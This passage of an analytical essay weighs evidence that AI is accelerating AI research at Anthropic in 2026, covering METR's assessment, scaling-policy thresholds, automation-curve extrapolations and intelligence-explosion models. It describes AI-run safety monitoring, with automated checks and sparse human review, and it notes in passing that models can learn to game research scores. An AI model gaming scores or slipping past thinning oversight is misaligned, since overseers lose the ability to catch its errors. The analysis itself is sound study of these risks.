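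In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. Chan and Huamani report that METR also found that the public report understated the acceleration overall. These positions are compatible because an early warning is meant to come while the risk is still low.

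The next public estimate came in late September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which according to Mowshowitz put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Because this is a minimum, it is consistent with both the August statement and METR's figure. Mowshowitz cited it to argue that METR's assessment should not have surprised people as much as it did. His argument has some force, but a company's minimum for its own speed-up is a different kind of evidence from the judgment of outsiders who have seen the data, even if they could not share most of what they saw.

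### The acceleration threshold

The difference between slightly under two and slightly over two matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company commits to safety measures that depend on what its models can do. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the two conditions in the version that took effect in July. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much to the research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI automating the research, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

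METR's figures don't translate directly into the policy's terms. The policy refers to overall capabilities, while METR measured well-specified tasks. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much, while METR's is the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If that period included a slow stretch, the policy sets a higher bar than METR's comparison. If AI was already helping noticeably by 2025, excluding that help might lower the baseline. The condition about causes is easier to meet because it requires only that AI be a plausible explanation, and METR's guess of 80% goes well beyond that. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

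In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the filing American companies make before they sell shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, it said it had met the threshold. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

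The policy allows this, because an expected doubling is enough to trigger it. That is a sensible trigger for a safety policy, since by the time a doubling shows up clearly in benchmark scores, the faster pace has already lasted for months. The statement shows that the people with access to the redacted evidence expected a doubling soon and were willing to tell investors so in a legal document. It doesn't confirm that Anthropic's progress had doubled, so forecasters who cite it as a second measurement alongside METR's are mistaken. Companies also have an incentive to include such warnings in securities filings, because they can face lawsuits for leaving out a known risk and have less to fear from warning of one that never arrives.

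### Capabilities become harder to measure

METR's assessment leaves open whether progress had also sped up on work that is hard to specify or grade. METR published relevant new tests of publicly available models on 20 November. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

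METR is best known for its "time horizon" chart, which tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need. For the original chart, METR timed people doing the tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes how the update added tasks that would take people far longer, and METR had to estimate their difficulty. Few evaluators can pay a specialist to spend months on a test question, so as models improve, the human completion times depend more and more on judgment. AECI has a similar weakness at the top of its scale, where the spacing between models depends on an assumption.

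The update also included open-ended tasks that resemble the parts of research people still do. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests. He was not surprised that models did badly on open-ended work, and he thought much more research was needed.

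Designing an evaluation is real AI research, and METR's staff are well placed to recognise a good one, so the models' complete failure is striking. It fits Anthropic's finding that people still direct most of the work. It is evidence against the idea that the laboratory could soon do without its staff, but not against the estimate of a doubling, because an AI with poor judgment can speed up a laboratory whose staff supply the judgment. The tests covered public models, and Anthropic's researchers were using stronger ones, though a model would need to be much stronger to go from producing no useful designs to producing them regularly.

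Ten days later METR tried measuring how much AI helps without relying on benchmark scales or people's own reports of their productivity. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours of their own working time to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

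This is close to the 1.9 from the benchmark index, but only by coincidence. The pilot compares a newer AI with an older one, on a task with a clear score, and counts only the hours in which people were actively working. The speedup over working without AI would be larger. For example, if Opus 4.6 had already made people 1.5 times as fast at such a task, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast as they were without AI. Outsiders could repeat the experiment with each new model to see whether the gains from one generation to the next were growing or shrinking, and the company would not have to reveal how it trains its models.

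## November 2026: extending the automation curve to 2027

METR's assessment covered progress up to October 2026. Within days of its release, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, wrote in a post that extending Anthropic's internal automation data would have Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with near full automation plausible by the end of that year. He added that this was consistent with other methods, and he credited Luc Feron. Mowshowitz reprinted the post on 9 November.

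Todd had been more doubtful earlier in the year, when he thought AI's help to researchers was probably too small to cause a large acceleration. In October, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found nearly all of them too slow, including his own from March 2025. Superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Epoch AI, whose scale Anthropic borrowed, calls extending a line on a graph a staple of AI forecasting and concedes that it works surprisingly well. But the good record of trend lines in general is weak support for a line through two points.

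Todd doesn't say which measure he is extrapolating. Mowshowitz introduced the post as an extrapolation of "the automation graph", which suggests the measure is the AI-led share, the 26% of work at AL4. Todd also doesn't specify the type of curve, which matters a great deal.

### The same two points, very different dates

The calculations here are an illustration, not Todd's own. They take the AI-led share as 1% in mid-February 2026 and 26% in mid-August.

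A straight line through these points rises by about four percentage points a month. It reaches 50% in about February 2027 and 100% in about February 2028.

A logistic curve is shaped like a stretched S. It starts slowly, climbs fastest in the middle and flattens near the top. On such a curve, the odds, meaning the AI-led share divided by the rest, grow by a constant factor each month. The odds were 1 to 99 in February and 26 to 74 in August, so they grew by a factor of about 1.8 a month. If they keep growing at that rate, the share passes 50% in early October 2026 and 90% around the start of February 2027.

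The ordinary logistic curve also assumes that the share will eventually approach 100%, which two points can't show. If 40% of the work never moves to AL4, the share can't exceed 60%. A logistic curve with that ceiling passes through the same two points but never reaches 90%.

| Curve | 50% AI-led | 90% AI-led | Share in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | February 2027 | Late November 2027 | 39% |
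| Logistic, ceiling of 100% | Early October 2026 | Start of February 2027 | 67% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 60% | Mid-November 2026 | Never | 50% |

The curves are already far enough apart that a single figure for November would rule out at least one of them.

Small errors in the data also matter, and their effect depends on the curve. Anthropic reported the February share only as under 1%. If it was 0.1%, the ordinary logistic curve passes 50% in mid-September 2026 and 90% in late November, while the straight line barely moves. An error in the August figure would affect the straight line more. 吕 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Anthropic accepts that the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads" is partly subjective. If a stricter judge had put the August share at 16%, the straight line would not reach 50% until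 October 2027, eight months later than before, while the logistic date would slip by only about seven weeks.

Todd's dates fit the straight line best. That line puts the AI-led share at about 69% in mid-2027 and 95% at the end of the year, which are reasonable readings of "leading" and "near full automation". On the ordinary logistic curve, which people usually fit to the spread of a new technology, Claude would lead 99% of the work by about the end of May 2027. If Todd used something close to a straight line, his forecast is slower than the logistic one. He may have used other data or another definition of "leading".

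There are arguments for both shapes. A logistic curve makes sense because the automated share can't exceed 100%, and because each success gives staff the confidence and tools to hand over more work. But people probably handed over the easiest tasks first, and if the rest are much harder, the rise could slow well before the halfway mark. Both shapes assume that nobody intervenes, although Anthropic expects its figures to shift if the leading companies agree to slow down.

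The agreement with other methods adds less support than it seems to. In June, Anthropic had cited growth in the length of software tasks that Claude could complete, from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later. If that length keeps doubling every four months, it will reach nearly five working weeks by July 2027. Lifland and colleagues also expected their Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but their calculation relied on METR's estimate. All these methods rely heavily on data from the same family of models at the same company over the same period. If Anthropic had an unusually good year, their forecasts would all be too optimistic.

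They also both lack a clear endpoint. Lifland and colleagues were unsure whether any finite task length would mark when AI could replace a company's programmers, and an AI-led share of 100% is not a reliable endpoint either.

### What the shares could mean for speed

Amdahl's law turns a share of work into a limit on speed. If the 26% of work that Claude led in August took no time at all, the whole would go at most 1.35 times as fast:

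1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

If instead the 90% of work at AL3 or above went twice as fast and the rest did not change, the whole would go 1.82 times as fast:

1 / (0.10 + 0.90/2) ≈ 1.82

Under this formula, the end of the automation curve matters far more than the beginning. If AI-led work took no time, a share of 50% would double the speed, 90% would multiply it by ten and 99% by a hundred. METR's February 2026 research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* uses this relation and assumes that automation approaches 100% without ever reaching it. The AI Futures Project, the group around Lifland and Kokotajlo, uses a logistic curve for coding that levels off at 105%, which means that AI automates all coding at some finite level of ability. These assumptions are hard to distinguish using data from the lower half of a curve, although only the first keeps a human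 bottleneck forever.

Both results above rest on assumptions that the index doesn't support. The first is that the percentages are shares of the time the work took before AI. If the AI-led tasks used to take 10% of researchers' time, the limit falls from 1.35 to 1.11, and if they used to take half, it rises to 2.

The second assumption is that tasks run one after another, so that every hour saved finishes the project an hour sooner. In practice, people work in parallel and spend time waiting. An agent that tidies a dataset during a training run doesn't make the run finish sooner. The months of training that Eth and Davidson count as an obstacle don't appear in any list of staff tasks. If waiting takes half of a project's calendar time, eliminating 26% of the staff's work makes the project only 1.15 times as fast.

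Amdahl's law also assumes that researchers need the same mix of tasks as before, which makes it too pessimistic. If setting up an experiment becomes almost free, a researcher can try ten versions of an idea instead of spending a week working out which is best. Kwa used a more general formula in his July analysis of Anthropic's code:

speed-up = (p·s^(σ−1) + 1 − p)^(1/(σ−1))

As before, p is the share of time the sped-up tasks used to take, and s is how many times faster they now go. The new term, σ, measures how well extra work of one kind makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is 0, the extra work doesn't help at all, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law.

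Kwa's numbers rule out that extreme for coding. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and needed a fixed amount of other work for each line, code output could at most have doubled, however fast the coding became, but it rose eightfold. Kwa argues that σ is probably at least 0.5. If σ is 0.5 and p is the AI-led share, the limit on the overall speedup rises from 1.35 to 1.83. If σ is 1, there is no limit, but the gains are still modest. Making AI-led tasks ten times as fast would make the whole about 1.8 times as fast.

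These figures apply to AI-led work only if it trades off against other research the way code does. AI-led work may well be less valuable on average. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, his estimate of the gain per researcher fell from about 2.8 to between 2.3 and 2.7.

Labour is also only one input to research. Kwa estimates that computing power grows threefold a year, which is enough by itself to multiply the total input by about 1.6 each year. A laboratory could therefore speed up even if its AI-led share stayed the same.

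As a rough check, METR's findings imply that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast in October. By Redwood Research's rough formula, staff would have to work about 3.7 times as fast to produce that speedup with unchanged computing power. Under the strict version of Amdahl's law, the 90% of work at AL3 or above would then have to go more than five times as fast, which is hard to believe of work where a person still makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. Most likely, the strict version is wrong and researchers are doing more of the work that has become quick to do. Extra computing power for experiments may also have contributed, or METR's estimate may be too high.

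### From AI-led to autonomous work

Todd's first date is for something Anthropic measures. His second, for near full automation by the end of 2027, requires progress beyond AL4. Even if every task at Anthropic reached AL4, a person would still request, correct and approve each one. If that took a tenth of the time the task used to take, each person could get through at most ten times as much work. The index has only one reading for AL5, which was zero in August, so forecasters have no trend to extend.

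Epoch AI's scale only ranks the levels, so there is no reason to expect the steps between them to be equal, and any forecast for AL5 depends on the assumed length of the last step. Suppose the average level keeps rising at the pace the bell-curve estimate gave for February to August, almost nine tenths of a level in six months. Half of the work would then reach AL5 in about May 2027 if the step from AL4 to AL5 is as long as the one from AL3 to AL4, or in July 2028 if it is three times as long.

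The last step may take longer, partly because mistakes accumulate when nobody corrects them. In May, Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding problems. At that rate, if errors were independent, it would complete a project of ten consecutive sessions without help about 6% of the time. To complete 90% of such projects, it would need to succeed in about 99% of sessions. However, agents can catch some of one another's errors. 吕 describes about 30,000 agents that do research and engineering at Anthropic, delegating tasks and correcting each other through a shared messaging system.

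The remaining decisions may also be the slowest for AI to learn. In the LessWrong post *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) separates two kinds of research taste. One is knowing which gains from small experiments will survive at full scale. A laboratory can train AI on this because the full-scale run eventually shows which gains held up. The other is knowing whether the score everyone is trying to raise reflects anything of value. Feedback on that is slow and fuzzy, and a model can learn to game the score.

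ronbodkin put this distinction into a version of the AI Futures Project's model. In it, AI's taste for what survives at scale improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, while its taste for what is worth measuring improves by only half of one. The model then predicts AI that outperforms top human experts in February 2029. If both kinds of taste improve at the faster rate, the date is June 2027.

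The slower rate is an assumption, so the 2029 date deserves no special trust. But changing this one unmeasured number moves the forecast by 20 months. The models failed to design useful evaluations in METR's November tests, which is some evidence for the slower rate, because designing an evaluation largely means deciding what is worth measuring.

Human review could slow research automation even if AI's judgment improves quickly. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half of their working week. If output doubled, reading it would take the whole week. Employees have built tools to keep track of the agents in response, and hiring managers now put more weight on judgment and autonomy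 than on technical expertise.

If a company in this position lets work queue for approval, a rising AI-led share brings little extra speed. It can instead check less, or have AI do the checking. Anthropic already relies on AI for most of its safety monitoring. According to 吕, agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and automated checks ran before every action and blocked about 0.002% of them. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 reached a human reviewer. That may work for spotting dangerous actions, but judging whether a research result is right is harder, and a missed mistake could end up in the next model.

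Company policy could therefore determine when work reaches AL5. Managers might stop requiring approval even though Claude had not improved at the work, or keep requiring it for years after Claude stopped needing it.

The last step could also happen quickly. If supervisors find they approve nearly everything unchanged, they will have little reason to keep reviewing, and many tasks could lose human review at about the same time. The AI-led share would give little warning of this, because AL4 covers both close and nominal supervision.

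## November 2026: does the acceleration compound?

Todd projected the share of research that Claude leads. On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment, Cotra instead projected the pace of progress and got a more dramatic result. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. Like other readers, she had to rely on METR's judgment of the evidence Anthropic withheld, including METR's reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the acceleration.

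### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

Cotra starts from METR's conclusions that Anthropic's pace has about doubled and that AI is probably the main reason. From these she infers that AI must be helping the researchers by far more than a factor of two.

AI speeds up the search for better methods but does not make chips arrive sooner, so methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The figure is 2.5 if methods account for two thirds of progress, as Redwood Research assumed (two thirds of 2.5, plus one third, is 2), and 3 if they account for half, as Davidson and Houlden assumed. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

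In Cotra's simple model of the search for methods, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

research speed = √(labour × compute)

If compute stays the same, labour has to speed up by between 4 and 9 times, which is the square of the gain in research speed.

Her last step accounts for discoveries getting harder. A laboratory that moves twice as fast also uses up its easy discoveries twice as fast, so AI has to help increasingly just to hold the new pace. Suppose hiring and new chips used to raise total research input by 50% a year, which was just enough to offset the growing difficulty. If methods now improve 2.5 times as fast, the required input grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Hiring and chips still supply a factor of 1.5, and AI must supply the rest, so its boost to labour has to grow about 3.4-fold a year. A boost that starts at 6.25 times would need to reach about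 11.5 times after six months and 21 times after a year.

Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. She asks readers to imagine each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and so thinking, reading and talking ten times as fast. Redwood Research calls this "serial labor acceleration". It is worth much more than giving each researcher nine assistants, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

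The tenfold figure is close to the twelvefold average from Anthropic's Slack polls, a match Cotra finds surprisingly good. By Redwood Research's formula, a twelvefold gain would almost triple the old pace. The polls could still be consistent with only a doubling if discoveries have become harder, as Cotra allows, or the staff may have overestimated their gains.

Cotra describes her estimate as very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. Redwood Research considered exponents for labour from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible. For research to go 2.5 times as fast, labour would have to speed up by about 21 times if the exponent is 0.3, or about 3.7 times if it is 0.7, before any allowance for discoveries becoming harder to make.

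Cotra thinks it is reasonable to assume by default that better models will speed researchers up further, which would bring the next models sooner. She calls METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. But the one-year figure depends on the acceleration compounding, and she calls the extrapolation behind it naive.

Her own model gives a reason for doubt, because in the illustration above AI's boost to labour has to more than triple every year to keep progress at twice its old pace. Progress accelerates further only if the boost grows faster than that. Staff estimates of the boost did more than triple in 2026, from about two times in February to four in the spring and twelve in October, but the surveys asked different people different questions.

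### How long each doubling takes

The following calculation is an illustration, not Cotra's model. Suppose the pace of AI progress doubles over one year. If the next doubling requires the same amount of progress, it takes six months, because progress now comes twice as fast. The one after that takes three months, and so on. The times add up to two years:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

But each doubling might require more progress than the last, because discoveries get harder or the remaining human tasks are harder to automate. If each doubling requires k times as much progress as the last, it takes k/2 times as long, and the total time is 1/(1 − k/2) years as long as k is below 2.

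| Progress needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Time until the pace is 16 times the original | Total for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 1.9 years | 2 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | 2.7 years | 4 years |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 years | No finite date |
| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | 8.1 years | No finite date |

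The finite totals are not literal predictions, since no real process doubles its pace infinitely many times. Something would stop the series, such as the time a training run takes or the physical limits of the chips. Even in the last row, which has no finite total, progress keeps accelerating and reaches 16 times its original pace in about eight years.

The first row gives a date like Cotra's. If the year to October 2026 was the first doubling, all later doublings would fit into the following year. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much progress as the last, the later doublings would take three years.

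METR's data can't show which row is right. We would need at least two doublings to tell whether they are getting easier or harder, and METR found roughly one. The assumption that it took a year is also uncertain, because the pace may have jumped within a few months and then stayed level.

METR has found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns so far, a finding Mowshowitz emphasises. This is the best public evidence for the upper rows, but readers cannot check the analysis behind it because it is redacted.

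### Counting research effort instead of progress

Economists have a similar way to assess whether the software feedback loop would compound. They use r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much useful AI work a given set of chips can do, and cumulative research effort is all the research done so far.

Suppose AI does all the research in a field that has accumulated 1,000 researcher-years of work. Each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1, another 1,000 researcher-years double the efficiency and therefore the number of researchers. Doubling cumulative effort again takes 2,000 more researcher-years, but twice as many researchers finish them in the same time as before. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice, so there are four times as many researchers and the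 next doubling of effort takes half as long. If r is 0.5, the number of researchers rises by only about 41%, and the next doubling takes about 41% longer.

Under full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. While people still do part of the research, the condition for acceleration is harder to meet, because better software does not produce more people.

An r only slightly above 1 would make little difference for years. If r stays constant, the pace of progress doubles after every r/(r − 1) doublings of software efficiency, which is two if r is 2, six if it is 1.2 and about fifteen if it is 1.07. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, or roughly 2.6 doublings. If fully automated research started at that pace, the pace would first double after about seven months with an r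 of 2, 20 months with 1.2, and more than four years with 1.07. All these times would be shorter if research suddenly sped up when it became fully automated.

A constant r above 1 corresponds to the top row of the table, where each doubling of the pace needs the same amount of progress. The lower rows are closer to the case where r falls as researchers use up the best ideas.

Davidson and Houlden, whose model was published through the research organisation Forethought, considered values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of about 1.2. The loop would fade at the low end of that range and explode at the high end.

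Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a single r hides an important distinction. If all research labour were interchangeable, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and he thinks the same about large numbers of mediocre AI systems. His model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the research output AI gets from each unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Each has its own version of r:

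efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

β is how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is a discount for duplicated research. η is how strongly better technology raises the output of each unit of compute, and μ is how quickly it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. As in Kwa's formula, σ is how well extra work on some tasks makes up for a shortage on others. For the loop to explode, both returns must exceed 1. Efficiency gains alone are not enough because the tasks that only people can do eventually limit progress, and capability gains alone are not enough because the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

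Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both estimates are very uncertain. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, and efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of them. His capability returns are high partly because he assumes that researchers can work around missing tasks fairly well (a σ of 0.61). Under that assumption, and with unlimited compute, AI that could do half of all research tasks would raise research output at most sixfold, but AI that could do 90% could raise it about 370-fold.

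The AI-led share in the Automation Index is closer to Tadepalli's capability condition than to his efficiency condition, because it measures which work people hand to AI rather than what each chip produces. By his estimates, capability is the condition less likely to fail, so even a rise in the share from 26% to 90% would leave open whether an explosion follows.

Estimates of efficiency progress are much less settled, differing by a factor of ten according to Tadepalli. He calculates that learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. None of his simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

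Estimates of how fast training efficiency improves differ widely. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the publicly known methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or a little less than doubled each year. That is far below the sixfold annual gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. The low figure leaves out reinforcement learning, companies' secret methods and any improvements that only pay off in large models, so it probably understates progress at the leading laboratories. Still, a model of the feedback loop could lead to opposite conclusions depending on which of the two figures is used.

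### Whether research can do without more chips

Tadepalli's model counts the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power their experiments need, which may be the more serious limit.

On 4 December, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities, but that compute was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so both sides could cite him. As evidence for the first claim, he wrote that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, which Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) highlights. Some of those models advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

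The two statements are compatible. Better methods can produce most of the improvement in models even if finding them takes a great many chips. The first statement makes a software feedback loop more plausible, but the second suggests that the loop might not run for long on the chips a company already has.

Kaplan's article responded to Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who had published data in November on how his company's pretraining loss had fallen since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve in reply but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One of these drawbacks also makes loss an imperfect measure of compounding,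 because the feedback loop could be accelerating without much change in the loss curve if AI were mainly speeding up the reinforcement learning stage.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, was the first attempt to use data from AI companies to estimate how far research labour can make up for a shortage of chips. In their baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so a company with enough AI researchers could accelerate without many more chips. Their other model accounts for the growing size of experiments near the frontier. In that model, labour can hardly replace compute, and a hundred times as many researchers with the same chips would achieve little more than before.

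Whitfill and Wu had limited data, especially on research compute and wages, and their results do not settle the question. The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If many improvements that work in small AI models disappear in large ones, the pessimistic model is closer to the truth.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Whether they are right affects how high r must be for fully automated research to accelerate on fixed chips. If better software increases only research labour, Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 for labour means r has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. If it also reduces the compute per experiment at the same rate, r only has to exceed 1. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of 1.2 is enough for acceleration in the second case but not the first, where the loop fades.

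A company can also get more from its chips by choosing better experiments. A researcher who finds the right answer in five tries needs half the computing power of one who takes ten. If AI became much better at choosing experiments, it would ease the compute shortage without new chips.

### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured AI's "experimental taste", the ability to design experiments on a given problem and draw the right conclusions from them. It was published in October, shortly before METR's assessment.

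Jaffe and Sherburn keep the benchmark's eight tasks secret so that models cannot train on them, but they describe a similar task that they did not use. A researcher receives a pool of raw web text in nine languages and has to pick about a tenth of it to train a small language model that predicts good text in all nine as well as possible. The pool contains over a hundred times as much Chinese as Zulu, along with spam, menus and cookie notices, so the researcher has to decide what to keep, what to repeat and what order to present it in.

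Jaffe and Sherburn separated judgment from programming skill by dividing the work between two agents. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. Each attempt may use one H100 graphics chip for up to 40 hours of computing, within 120 hours in total.

They also recruited 24 human experts, whose recent employers included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about their subject. At least two experts then attempted each task with the same coding agent and limits. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The best attempt became the human baseline.

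The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert takes 20 hours of computing to reach some score and a model takes 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). By Redwood Research's formula, using chips 2.3 times as efficiently would make research about 1.45 times as fast with no new hardware.

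Between 2023 and December 2025, the multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every three months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). If that rate continued for another year, the best model would use chips about 37 times as well as the best human expert.

But Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the final scores, regardless of how much computing each attempt used, and found no acceleration. Relative to the experts, final scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period. Both results can be true because progress on a task tends to slow down. A model that reaches the expert's score in half the time may find only small further gains in the remaining hours. For compounding, this means AI may soon find the available improvements much faster without finding much bigger ones.

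The tasks are also simpler than real research. Each has a clear score and needs only one chip, while companies run experiments across thousands. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The similar drops don't suggest that the trend would be slower on messier work, though two models are limited evidence.

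Models may also be better than the results suggest. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, so a laboratory could afford to let the model think for much longer. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for results, it seemed to use chips about 1.4 times as well, at roughly 50% more cost. The interval for that estimate ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect. If the effect is real, companies could replace some experiments with more thinking by the model.

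A perfect researcher would not need most experiments, because it could predict their results. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how well models can do this, using 1,173 experiments from their study. The best models had closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the smallest possible error. If the trend continued, models would close 90% of the gap in October 2030. That is slow compared with a multiplier that doubles every three months, and it suggests that AI will need real experiments for some time.

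None of the 540 final submissions by models in the study contained a component that was new to the research literature, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. The best model submissions mostly combined known techniques. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much, so the result doesn't show that people are better at inventing. The strongest experts did, however, measure how much results varied by chance and ignore improvements smaller than that, which Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did. In a laboratory that builds each model on the findings of the last, mistaking chance variation for improvement would do harm repeatedly.

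### Choosing the problem

TasteVal gives every participant a problem to solve, so it cannot measure how well they choose problems. This limitation matters a lot when Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, using Kokotajlo's August settings. The chance that better taste alone would make successive gains come faster rises from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the ability to choose problems improves as fast as the ability to design experiments.

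Several other tests suggest that models lag behind in choosing what to study. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions.

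*IdeaTaste* (2026) finds a different weakness by comparing more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers that researchers in four areas of computer science later published. The models were fairly good at finding the directions a field was working on, but did worse at turning a direction into a concrete approach. However, the benchmark rewards proposals that resemble what people did, so an excellent idea that no human researcher had would count as a miss. It could therefore underrate the kind of originality that matters most. TASTE has a milder form of the same problem, because it treats the researchers' preferences as correct.

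Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, replies that AI research may not need much of this ability. Critics of AI in mathematics point out that it proves theorems but shows little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields. Patel answers that it has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without doing either. He thinks the weakness matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept may be worth more to them than a hundred proofs. AI companies mostly want to know whether a method makes models better, and a sustained search through combinations of known ideas suits that goal well.

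Patel's example is the transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented it two years earlier, because its central mechanism, attention, was already known. A system that tried combinations of existing techniques might have found it sooner.

He is probably right about much of the everyday work, and TasteVal's results support him, since the best submissions also mostly combined known techniques. But the comparison with mathematics is too favourable, because a computer can check a proof with certainty, while in AI research somebody has to decide which results to trust and what to measure. METR's November tests of evaluation design suggest that people still had to do this.

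Its effect on compounding depends on how much of the research people still do. Jaffe and Sherburn examine this with a model from *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, AI progress sustains itself only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by roughly 17%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9%, below that threshold, but they did not count improvements in taste.

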